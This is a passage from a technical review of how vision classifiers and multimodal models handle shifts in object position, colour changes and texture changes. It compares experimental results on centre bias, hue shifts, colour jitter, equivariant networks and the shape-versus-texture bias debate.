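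Removing the position codes improved accuracy on EuroSAT, where a river can be anywhere in the image, and greatly reduced it on SVHN, where the network has to identify the middle digit. Choosing the whole set-up to suit each dataset raised accuracy from 90.7% to 92.4% on EuroSAT and from 90.9% to 94.8% on SVHN.

An object's position matters somewhat in classifying ordinary photographs. If a photograph shows two objects, its label usually describes the one in the centre, so position helps a classifier choose between them.

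Bruintjes and van Gemert also multiplied all the position codes by a single number, which training can reduce towards zero to weaken the effect of position. This raised accuracy on EuroSAT from 90.7% to 91.8% and made no clear difference on CIFAR-10.

The method finds the setting that best suits the training collection, which may not be the setting the task requires. If photographers put most dogs in the centre, relying on the centre will improve the score even when the classifier is meant to find dogs anywhere in the picture. Relying on the centre can also raise scores on test sets. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) compared accuracy when zooming in on the centre of pictures with accuracy when zooming in on other parts. The largest gap was about one to five points on ImageNet, but around 25 points on ImageNet-A and 23 on ObjectNet, two collections designed to be difficult. Higher scores on those two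 may partly reflect better zooming.

### Moving the object itself

In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) tested large shifts in object position. They cut out the rectangle around the object (its bounding box) in each ImageNet picture and filled the hole with a generative model. They then pasted the object at one of three sizes in the centre or top right corner of either its original background or one from another picture.

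The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, the best of the five networks they compared. On unedited pictures, it scored 86%.

| Width of object | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Other background, centre | Other background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | 60% | 50% | 20% | 15% |
| 84 pixels | 74% | 70% | 51% | 46% |
| 112 pixels | 80% | 77% | 67% | 61% |

Moving the object to the corner lowered accuracy by three to nine points. Changing the background lowered it much more, by up to 39 points for the smallest objects. Some of the drop from 86% must come from the editing, since the pasted rectangles have visible edges and include scraps of the old background. But these flaws affect the centre and the corner equally, so the comparison between the two positions is fair.

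Standard augmentation made a ResNet-50 more sensitive to object position. Trained without it, the network scored 47% on the largest objects against another background, whether they were in the centre or the corner. Training with a modern set of augmentations raised its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 76% to 80%, but its accuracy on those objects was 45% in the centre and 36% in the corner. A developer who looked only at the ordinary test score would have chosen the network that was more sensitive to position.

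Training directly on moved objects worked much better. Fatima and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of pictures from every combination of size, position and background. For the smallest objects on another background, accuracy rose from 12% to 55% in the centre and from 7% to 54% in the corner. However, they used the same corner for training and testing, so this is evidence of what Azulay and Weiss call partial invariance. The network might still do worse with objects in other corners, such as the bottom left.

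*ForAug* (2025) varies object position more widely by combining cut-out objects with new backgrounds throughout training. In tests with objects placed in each cell of a three-by-three grid, the accuracy of networks trained this way varied less from cell to cell. This consistency is also learned from examples, so it is not guaranteed for positions or kinds of object that training left out.

### Vision-language and multimodal models

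Models that learn from pictures and text have similar weaknesses. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) reports a centre bias in CLIP and related models. Its test pictures keep an object's size and background fixed and place the object in either the central cell of a grid or an outer one. *CIVET* (2025) moved simple shapes around a nine-by-nine grid and asked multimodal models about them. LLaVA-NeXT 13B named the shape correctly 83% and 90% of the time in the two top corners, but 100% of the time in almost every cell in the lower part of the picture.

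Small shifts can also change chatbots' answers about pictures. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) applied sideways wrap-around shifts of up to 16 pixels to 560 pictures, each paired with a question that has a short fixed answer. At least one of the shifts changed the answer for 19% of the pictures with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A single shift changed the answer 8% of the time with GPT-4o and 7% with Gemini. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures don't show how well today's leading models do.

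*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on newer models that anyone can download. For Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model, 6.2% of shifts changed the answer, and 16.8% of pictures had at least one shift that did so. In one set of 27,944 shifted pictures, 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points.

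The larger models tested by Wani and colleagues weren't more stable than the smaller ones. The study combined shifts with other edits, including rotation, resizing and added text, and counted the pictures for which any edit changed the answer. That share rose from 38% to 48% between the 2-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, and from 47% to 67% between the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, although each larger model was more accurate. Added text accounts for some of the increase, so the figures don't show how much size affects stability under shifts alone.

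## Changes of colour

The colours in a photograph of a brown dog can change because the light changes or because someone shifts every hue by the same amount, removes the colour, or recolours only the dog. The table shows what each change does to the red, green and blue values, from 0 to 255, of one pixel of the dog's coat and one pixel of the grass.

| Change | Dog's coat | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150, 100, 50 | 80, 140, 60 |
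| Warmer light (red × 1.2, blue × 0.8) | 180, 100, 40 | 96, 140, 48 |
| Hue shift of 120° | 50, 150, 100 | 60, 80, 140 |
| Colour removed | 109, 109, 109 | 113, 113, 113 |
| Dog alone recoloured green | 50, 150, 100 | 80, 140, 60 |

The requirement is mainly about changes to the colour of the object alone. These are the hardest colour changes to make, because the tester needs an outline of the object or a generative model. *SeFaR* used them to find failures that depend on a vehicle's colour. Most experiments instead recolour the whole picture, which makes their results harder to interpret, because a classifier that fails on a green dog on blue grass may be reacting to the strange scene and not to the dog's colour.

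### Hue, saturation and brightness

Hue is a colour's position on the colour wheel, measured as an angle. Red is at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Saturation is how colourful a pixel is, from grey to vivid. Value, a simple measure of the pixel's brightness, is the largest of its red, green and blue intensities.

The dog's coat has a value of 150, a saturation of (150 − 50)/150, or 67%, and a hue of 30°, since brown is a dark orange. A shift of 120° moves the hue to 150°, which is green, and leaves the saturation and value unchanged. Greyscale conversion, which takes a weighted average of the red, green and blue numbers, gives 109 before the shift and 114 after it, so the brightness hardly changes.

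However, the pixel has moved by √(100² + 50² + 50²), or about 122 levels, in red, green and blue values. If every pixel in a 224 by 224 picture moved that far, the Euclidean distance between the two pictures, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, would be about 108, far above the usual bound of 3.

Some pixels change more in brightness. The grass keeps its value of 140, but its grey level falls from 113 to 81, because green has a much larger weight than blue in the average. A hue shift can therefore change a picture's pattern of light and dark as well as its colours.

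### Hue shifts, from 2018 to current models

An early experiment made classifiers look extremely fragile to changes of colour. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) tested VGG-16 on CIFAR-10's small photographs. They shifted each picture's hue by a random amount and its saturation by an amount that could grow with each attempt, stopping when VGG-16 mislabelled the picture or after 1,000 attempts. Accuracy fell from 93.6% to 5.7%.

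That figure describes the worst of up to 1,000 edits, and the later edits could leave a picture nearly grey or garish. The first edit, which changed only the hue, made the network misclassify just over 14% of pictures. None of the ten classes, such as "truck" and "frog", is defined by colour, so these were still real failures.

A network adversarially trained against small pixel perturbations did only slightly better, with its accuracy falling from 87.3% to 8.4%. This is unsurprising, since hue shifts change pixel values far more than the perturbations it was trained on.

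Current models differ widely in how well they tolerate changes of colour. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, applied one random hue shift to ImageNet pictures and tested 36 models. The last column shows the share of each model's correctly classified pictures that it got wrong after the shift.

| Model | Accuracy before | Lost after the shift |
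|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B-32 (OpenAI) | 59.6% | 27.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.0% | 14.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 85.7% | 7.7% |
| SigLIP 2 (larger version) | 74.1% | 6.3% |
| DINOv2-G | 86.7% | 2.1% |

The number of training pictures doesn't explain the differences. A CLIP ViT-B-32 trained on two billion pictures lost 23.9%, while DINOv2 was trained on only 142 million. Larger DINOv2 models lost less than smaller ones, but even the smallest, which is about as accurate as ResNet-50 on unedited pictures, lost only 7.0%. One likely reason is that this type of self-supervised training leads a network to produce similar outputs for recoloured versions of the same picture.

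### Which classes lose most without colour

Averages hide large differences between classes. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) converted ImageNet's validation pictures to greyscale and classified them with GoogLeNet, a convolutional network. They measured precision for each group of classes, which is the share of pictures assigned to a group that actually belong to it.

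| Group | Change in precision (points) |
|---|---|
| Dishes | −67 |
| Fruits | −60 |
| Vegetables | −43 |
| Wheeled vehicles | −3 |
| Measuring instruments | −1 |
| Electronic equipment | 0 |

The network often mistook greyscale food for tableware, cookware or fish. Accuracy fell only slightly for most manufactured objects, which appeared in many colours in the training pictures. The exceptions were objects that nearly always had the same colour in those pictures. Accuracy fell by 84 points for lifeboats, 58 for tennis balls, 48 for jack-o'-lanterns and 42 for lipsticks.

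Colour helps a classifier tell a lemon from a lime, but a lifeboat painted grey is still a lifeboat, and its distinctive shape is enough to identify it. A network that fails to recognise it has learned to rely on colour, a shortcut that caused no errors on the training pictures.

How much a classifier needs colour also depends on how finely it has to distinguish objects. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), which used 16 broad categories, greyscale lowered the accuracy of three networks by 4.8% on average, and people's by 1.9%. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) reports that greyscale raised another network's error rate from 27.5% to 51.1% on a set of ImageNet pictures, which have narrower classes. For some tasks, colour adds almost nothing. According to *What's color got to do with it?* (2023), face recognition networks trained on greyscale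 pictures perform about as well as those trained on colour ones.

### Objects in unusual colours

Objects that really have unusual colours test colour invariance more directly than greyscale images do. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (Singh, Bay and Mirabile, 2020) compared convolutional networks on pictures in natural colours, greyscale and unnatural colours. The networks often relied heavily on colour, though pre-training could reduce this.

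*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tests whether CLIP still recognises fruit and vegetables when their colour changes. The researchers combined 37 kinds of fruit and vegetable with nine colours, searched the web for phrases such as "purple lemon", and removed irrelevant results by hand. An older version of CLIP named 81.0% of ordinary pictures correctly, but only 51.3% of the collected ones. It tended to mistake a yellow aubergine for something else yellow, such as a lemon.

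Colour can't account for the whole 30-point drop, because the new collection also includes sketches and drawings. But some of its combinations, such as green apples, are normal, which should have made the test easier. The mistakes with yellow aubergines are better evidence than the overall score, because they show that the label depended on the colour.

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested multimodal models more broadly, using 493 pictures, each with a multiple-choice question whose answer doesn't depend on colour. It shifted the hue by 90°, 180° or 270° in the whole picture, in the object the question was about, or in the largest unrelated region, giving nine edited versions of each picture. A model scored a point for a picture only if it answered correctly on the original and all nine edited versions.

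The open-weight model InternVL2.5-78B scored 86.2%, Gemini 2 Flash 70.7% and GPT-4o 46.2%. GPT-4o's score rose to 69.9% when it reasoned step by step before answering. The rule is strict enough that a model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each version would score only 74%. The scores also count mistakes on the original pictures, so they don't isolate the effect of colour. Newer models have replaced all three.

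More recent models still have trouble with colour when a picture contradicts common sense. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), most models scored about 30% on questions about the colour of counterintuitive objects. Naming an object's colour is a different skill from invariance to colour, because a model could call a blue strawberry red and still identify it as a strawberry. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) includes 575 pictures that would suit a test of invariance, since the researchers changed each object's hue but kept its texture and shading. However, its colour questions require a model to name the object's colour, not the object.

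### Random recolouring and networks built for hue shifts

The simplest remedy is colour jitter, which recolours training pictures at random. A second builds the response to hue into the network. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) does this by applying each filter three times, with its colour weights rotated by 0°, 120° and 240° around the colour wheel.

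A colour rotation of 120° only swaps the three colour values. Red moves to green, green to blue and blue to red, which is how the coat pixel went from 150, 100, 50 to 50, 150, 100. If the colours of the whole picture rotate by 120°, the filter's three outputs swap places but keep their values, so the layer is equivariant to the rotation. A later step can make the result invariant by keeping only the largest of the three.

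The table compares the remedies on three datasets: Flowers, with 102 kinds of flower; Cars, labelled by make and model; and ImageNet. Each cell gives accuracy on the original pictures, then average accuracy over hue shifts around the full colour wheel. The equivariant network here uses the new layers only in the first two of its four stages.

| Network | Flowers | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
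| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 66.8% → 13.4% | 76.5% → 55.6% | 69.7% → 54.7% |
| With colour jitter | 68.8% → 68.4% | 80.6% → 80.7% | 69.4% → 67.1% |
| Equivariant | 68.4% → 33.3% | 77.1% → 68.2% | 70.0% → 62.3% |
| Equivariant, with jitter | 71.7% → 71.4% | 80.3% → 80.3% | 69.4% → 68.7% |

Most of the improvement came from jitter. The equivariant design helps less by itself because its guarantee covers only hue shifts that are multiples of 120°, and on Flowers its accuracy peaked at those shifts. By Lengyel and colleagues' formula, an equivariant layer with three-by-three filters also needs about four times as many multiplications as an ordinary layer with the same number of channels. They used narrower layers to keep the number of parameters equal. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) extends the approach to saturation and brightness.

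Neither remedy fully protects a classifier when someone searches for a recolouring that it gets wrong. Hosseini and Poovendran allowed up to 1,000 attempts per picture, and retraining VGG-16 on recoloured pictures raised its accuracy under this search from 5.7% to 69.1%. Its accuracy on unedited pictures fell from 93.6% to 89.9%.

Training a network to rely on shape isn't enough to make it invariant to colour either. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, trained a ResNet-34 partly on pictures with altered textures, which made it favour shape. It scored 62.5% on greyscale ImageNet pictures, almost the same as an ordinary ResNet-34 (62.4%). They got better results by training one network only on greyscale pictures, then training another on colour pictures while also teaching it to match the first network's output scores. The second network scored 69.5% in greyscale and 74.6%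 in colour, where the ordinary network scored 73.9%.

### The cost when colour carries the label

Colour jitter lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet as a whole by only 0.3 points, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that such averages can hide losses in classes with distinctive colours. Accuracy falls much more when colour is part of the label, as Lengyel and colleagues showed with handwritten digits in red, green and blue. The network had to name both the digit and its colour, which made 30 classes, some with far fewer training examples than others.

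An ordinary network scored 71.6%. One given only greyscale images scored 24.2%, since it could do little more than guess between the three colours. An equivariant network that kept all three outputs of each filter scored 91.4%. It could apply what it had learned about the shape of a red 7 to a blue 7 while still distinguishing the two. This is the main advantage of equivariance over jitter, which would give a blue 7 the label "red 7" in training.

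The same problem affects robots. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026), a robot had to distinguish red objects from pink ones. Simple colour augmentation lowered its success rate under normal light from 65% to 50%, and in three-quarters of the failures it grasped an object of the wrong colour. The paper's training method reached 82.5% under normal light and 72.5% under coloured light chosen to mislead the robot. The drop in success therefore comes from careless recolouring, and developers can avoid much of it.

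*Planckian Jitter* (2022) proposes recolouring training pictures by varying only the colour of the light, within physically realistic limits. A network trained this way can still learn that lemons are yellow, and the method improved on ordinary colour jitter in tasks where an object's own colour matters. But it isn't designed to make a network invariant to an object being repainted.

### Neglect of the object or use of a real cue

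A classifier that depends on colour may still encode information about what the object is. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) tests for this information in five networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, by training simple classifiers on the networks' internal representations of greyscale pictures. The pictures show 708 kinds of object, each with a usual colour.

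These classifiers could still identify many of the objects. They could also predict an object's usual colour, even for kinds of object left out of their training. With the largest DINOv2, they predicted the right colour 48% of the time, while always guessing the most common colour would have been right 14% of the time. For four of the five networks, the predicted colour matched the usual colour of the predicted object in roughly 55% to 65% of cases. The networks evidently connect objects with their colours rather than just registering coloured pixels. Chen and colleagues caution that a simple classifier may extract information that the network doesn't use in its answers.

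Overall, the evidence doesn't support the claim that classifiers rely on colour alone. Kihara and colleagues' ordinary network kept most of its accuracy on greyscale images, and DINOv2-G lost almost no accuracy when hues were shifted. Using colour is reasonable for classifying fruit and flowers.

Sensitivity to colour is harder to justify on Cars. A car's paint doesn't determine its make or model, yet hue shifts lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 21 points, because nothing in its training discouraged it from relying on colour. Training with jitter removed that loss and raised accuracy on the original pictures by four points, so the network could learn to do without colour.

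## Changes of texture

Texture is a pattern that repeats across a surface, such as fur, bark or knitting. Repainting a car changes its colour but leaves its metal surface smooth, while a dog whose smooth coat turns curly has a new texture. Shape is the object's outline and the arrangement of its parts. A classifier must still label a dog "dog" when its coat changes but its shape doesn't.

No short formula describes a change of texture, so most researchers have used substitutes, either covering the picture with another picture's texture or smoothing the texture away. Their experiments led to a long dispute about whether classifiers recognise objects by texture or by shape. This is a slightly different question from whether a classifier gives the same label when the texture changes.

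### Where texture ends and shape begins

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, so that any part looks much like any other. Under this definition, a photograph of many bottles side by side is a texture, while a single bottle is a shape. The paper counts all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form as shape, including those inside the silhouette.

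Small details are hard to class as texture or shape. A dog's eye or the tip of its ear may fit into a patch 40 pixels wide, but it isn't a repeated pattern. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) calls such details local shape. By its definition, the photograph of many bottles contains a lot of local shape as well as texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires a texture to repeat within patches of several sizes, as a honeycomb does. A network that responds only to small patches can therefore count as texture-based in one study and shape-based in another.

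### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues made shape and texture point to different labels, which they call a cue conflict. The test has five steps:

1. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as "cat" and "bottle", and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.
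2. A style-transfer program combined an object with a texture. For a cat and elephant skin, it produced an image with the contours of the cat and the small-scale statistics of the skin.
3. They made 1,280 of these images. In 80 of them, shape and texture came from the same category, so the team left those out of the count.
4. Four networks and ten people assigned each image to one of the 16 categories.
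5. The team discarded answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture, and calculated the share of the remaining answers that followed the shape. This share is the shape bias.

Suppose a network gives the shape's label for 200 of the 1,200 images, the texture's label for 600 and some other label for 400. Its shape bias is 200/(200 + 600), or 25%.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks, all trained on ImageNet, had shape biases of 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). ResNet-50 labelled the cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant".

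The team told another ten people to ignore the shapes and pick the texture, but they still often picked the shape. A network trained on the Open Images collection instead of ImageNet had a similar texture bias. The networks still leaned towards texture, but less strongly, when the team cut textures to fit an object's silhouette and left the background white.

### Training on restyled pictures

To find out where the bias came from, Geirhos and colleagues restyled every ImageNet picture to look like a randomly chosen painting from a set of 79,434. The contours mostly survived, but the local texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the ordinary pictures. The convolutional design therefore doesn't force a network to rely on texture, but training on ordinary ImageNet pictures does little to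 make it use anything else.

Training only on restyled pictures lowered accuracy on ordinary ones from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds and then fine-tuning on ordinary pictures raised accuracy slightly, from 76.1% to 76.7%. All of these networks are now far behind the best classifiers, but researchers still use the cue-conflict images to test new classifiers.

### Preferring shape and tolerating a new texture

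Shape bias measures a preference between two conflicting cues. Invariance to texture is about whether the right label survives when the texture changes. A classifier can have a strong preference for shape and still fail this requirement, because the shape-bias formula ignores every answer that matches neither cue. Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models, which would give these results on 1,200 images:

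| | Shape's label | Texture's label | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96 | 24 | 1,080 | 80% |
| Model B | 960 | 240 | 0 | 80% |

If the cat with elephant skin still counts as a cat, model A gets 8% of the images right and model B gets 80%, yet they have the same shape bias. A model's shape bias can even rise while it gets worse at recognising shapes, as long as the number of texture answers it gives falls by a larger proportion than the number of shape answers.

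When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose from all 1,000 labels for the original images, the networks gave the shape's label for an average of 4% of the images and the texture's label for 21%. The shape bias excludes the remaining three-quarters of the answers, which is a practical problem with these images.

A classifier may label a cat with the texture of elephant skin as an elephant, yet still recognise a cat whose fur is blurred, because the blur doesn't suggest another animal.

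A test of invariance should change the texture and count how often the classifier still gives the right label. Geirhos and colleagues ran a similar test with their restyled ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 had the right label among its five highest scores for 92.9% of ordinary pictures, but for only 16.4% of restyled ones. Restyling also changes colours and can hide parts of an object, so texture doesn't account for the whole drop. But a ResNet-50 trained on restyled pictures scored 79.0% on new ones by the same measure, so most of them still contained enough information to identify the object.

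### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues deny that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks are biased towards texture. They have three complaints about the cue-conflict images:

- The textures include colour and local shape. A "chair texture", for example, still contains recognisable pieces of chairs.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture receives more evidence for the texture's label.
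- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape.

The silhouette experiment somewhat supports the second complaint, since the bias shrank when the texture no longer covered the background. The third complaint can't explain the networks' answers, because the networks were never shown the icons.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, rather than setting cues against each other. They used 800 ImageNet pictures from 16 categories, and 20 people took part. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces. A six-by-six grid also broke up local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

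The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each classifier kept.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
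| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Breaking up local shape did much more harm than smoothing texture, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks depended mainly on local shape. Modern training reduced this dependence without changing the network's design. CLIP's results were closest to people's.

A ResNet-50 had classified most of the 800 pictures with high confidence, so they were probably easier than average. In a further test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after the six-by-six shuffle. Local shape still mattered more than texture for 88% of classes, but losing 38% of accuracy to smoothing is a serious failure of invariance. The classes that depended most on texture included "bath towel" and "Chesapeake Bay retriever", a dog breed with a wavy coat. For these classes, the correct label may depend partly on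 texture.

### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues then trained the same design, ResNet-50, on five medical datasets and five sets of aerial or satellite images. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that 0 was the accuracy of guessing and 1 was the accuracy on unedited pictures.

On medical images, removing colour usually reduced classifiers' performance the most. Smoothing texture reduced it moderately for tissue slides and blood cells, but made little difference for photographs of the retina or skin lesions. Removing colour did not reduce performance on chest X-rays, which are already grey.

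Smoothing lowered accuracy substantially on all five aerial and satellite datasets. Pretraining on ImageNet reduced the accuracy lost by removing texture or colour, by up to 20%, but the overall pattern changed little.

These differences reflect what the labels mean. Ploughed fields and residential areas have no typical outline, and their repeated patterns of furrows or roofs largely distinguish them. Replacing that pattern would often change the correct label, so a land-use classifier should respond to the pattern.

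### What defenders of the original finding can reply

The two kinds of editing weren't equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in place, while the six-by-six shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network that used both features equally would therefore probably do worse on the shuffled images than on the smoothed ones. Burgert and colleagues did get similar results when they compared the three fields using a stronger blur, which left about 35% of the texture, but that blur also removed about a third of the shape.

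Shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, the team drew the edges from an eight-by-eight shuffle onto unshuffled pictures. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% with the full shuffle. The lines therefore explain much of the loss, but far from all of it.

The remaining disagreement is partly about definitions. Each piece of a six-by-six grid is about 37 pixels wide, and much of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape would count as part of a texture under Geirhos and colleagues' definition. Both teams found that the older networks could recognise objects without their overall form. ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the image of the object was cut into nine shuffled pieces, but people kept 97%. This test therefore shows which cues an observer doesn't need, and people who don't need the outline may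 still follow it when it conflicts with other cues.

The older networks often followed a misleading texture when one was present, but smoothing the texture away did less harm than breaking up local shape. Both findings can be true, and neither supports the claim that the networks were invariant to texture.

### Showing shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity by building a new test from 6,000 photographs in 20 classes. Ten of the classes, such as "hourglass", are easiest to recognise by shape, and ten, such as "strawberry", by texture. Each test image shows only one of the two cues. They checked the images with 88 people and scored agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For textures, agreement was 0.80 on the new images but only 0.29 on the old cue-conflict ones, where people often disagreed about which texture they saw.

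Each image's score is 1 divided by the right label's rank among the network's 1,000 labels, so first place scores 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. The average over the shape images measures how well a network uses shape alone, and the average over the texture images does the same for texture. Texture preference is the texture average divided by the sum of the two averages.

ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on the new images, compared with 0.77 on the old ones. This gives Burgert and colleagues only limited support, because Kim and colleagues chose classes for which both shape and texture would be easy to recognise, which makes a result near one half more likely.

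Separate scores for shape and texture are more useful than a measure of which cue a network prefers. Adversarial training made networks look much more shape-biased on the old test, but it didn't improve their use of either cue on the new one. Among versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to use both cues better. Kim and colleagues call these scores "sensitivity", but they measure how well a network recognises each cue in isolation, not whether it gives a photographed dog the same label when the texture of its coat changes.

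### Shape bias in CLIP and multimodal models

Models trained on pictures and text follow shape more often than the older networks did. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports shape biases between 52.9% and 73.8% for multimodal language models on the original cue-conflict test. A large version of CLIP scored about 60%. Rewording the question varied the bias only from 49% to 72%, still far below the 96% found in people.

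On average, the multimodal models gave either the shape's or the texture's label for 78.9% of the images, and 61.6% of those answers matched the shape, so the models named the shape for only about half of all the images. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which included GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0.

CLIP's preference between texture and shape changes during training. In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) tested saved copies of one OpenCLIP model from the start of training to its 65th pass through the data. The model's texture bias was strong in the first few passes and then gradually fell, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures kept rising. A single figure for CLIP's shape bias therefore depends on how long the model was trained.

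A more demanding test uses visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, gave a model credit only if it labelled both pictures in a pair correctly. A model can't tell the two pictures apart by local texture, because their pieces are identical.

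A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels got 24% of the anagram pairs right, and a SigLIP model of the same size got 78%, although their ImageNet accuracies were 76% and 75%. ResNet-50 got 17% of the pairs right, and the best of the 86 models came close to human accuracy. Models like SigLIP can use the arrangement of parts, which should help when a texture changes, but the anagrams don't test this because the texture stays the same.

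### Results from 2026

Imagen, an image generator that researchers had adapted to classify pictures, seemed to match people on the original test, with a shape bias of 99%. The researchers suggested that learning to generate images might be the reason. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler explanation, that Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes most of the fine texture. When Wolff, Klein and colleagues blurred or shrank the test images for an ordinary OpenCLIP model, its shape bias rose steadily from 60%, enough to account for Imagen's advantage.

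The OpenCLIP model itself hadn't changed, so a developer can raise a classifier's shape bias by hiding texture from it. This may also keep the label the same when fine texture changes. But the classifier can then no longer use texture to recognise classes that depend on it.

Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested more recent multimodal models on a related conflict, using images that combined the coarse structure of one picture with the fine detail of another. People named the coarse picture 79.5% of the time, InternVL3.5-8B 60.4%, Qwen3.5-9B 55.8% and Gemma-4-12B 44.1%. Fine detail includes sharp edges as well as texture, so this is only indirect evidence about texture. Asking these models and a smaller Gemma to name the coarse picture raised the rate only to between 56.5% and 67.5%. Instructions worked much better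 in some other conflicts. For example, when a picture of one object had the name of another written across it, the same models named the pictured object or the written one, as instructed, at least 96% of the time.

Standard training can still produce a preference for texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that ordinary image networks mostly classified by texture when tested on images made from TinyImageNet with conflicting shape and texture, and that adding language guidance during training clearly shifted them towards shape.

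### Whether a preference for shape makes classifiers more robust

Geirhos and colleagues argued that shape-based recognition makes a network more robust, because noise, rain and snow disturb textures more than outlines. They tested this on ImageNet-C, a set of pictures with 15 kinds of damage such as noise, blur and fog. Training on both ordinary and restyled pictures lowered ResNet-50's error index from 76.7 to 69.3. But despite its 81% shape bias, the network trained only on restyled pictures scored 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network.

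Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the effect on shape bias from the effect on robustness by training networks on edge maps, which show an object's contours but not its texture. They used a small network and 20 ImageNet classes. Of 400 conflict images, the network trained on ordinary pictures classified 63 by shape, the one trained with restyled pictures 144, and the one trained with edge maps 155. Only training with restyled pictures made the network considerably more robust to image damage such as blur.

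The most robust network in the study learned from restyled edge maps with the original photographs laid over them. Restoring the photographs' textures strongly reduced its shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles in the training images make the network robust, and that the higher shape bias is a by-product. This is good evidence against the original explanation, at least for convolutional networks of that size.

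*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports that networks with a higher shape bias were usually more robust to changes of style but less robust to noise. A developer who wants invariance to texture may gain from training on restyled pictures, but can't assume the same network will classify images from a noisy camera reliably.

During CLIP's training, texture bias and sensitivity to noise both peaked early and then fell, with a correlation of 0.62. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues suggest a shared cause, but many other properties of a network change over the same period.

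The ability to use shape seems to matter more than a preference for it. Doshi and colleagues found that training on restyled pictures greatly raised shape bias but hardly improved anagram scores. Across their models, robustness to noise correlated at 0.81 with the anagram score and at 0.62 with shape bias. But the models also differed in size, design and training data, any of which could have improved both the anagram score and robustness.

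## Finding failures with generated images

To test whether a classifier depends on a dog's coat, a tester needs a second picture of the same dog with a different coat, but no general formula can repaint fur. Making a clear sky cloudy is just as hard. A program would have to find the sky between tree branches and in window reflections, then soften the shadows on the ground, and a rule written for one photograph would not work on another.

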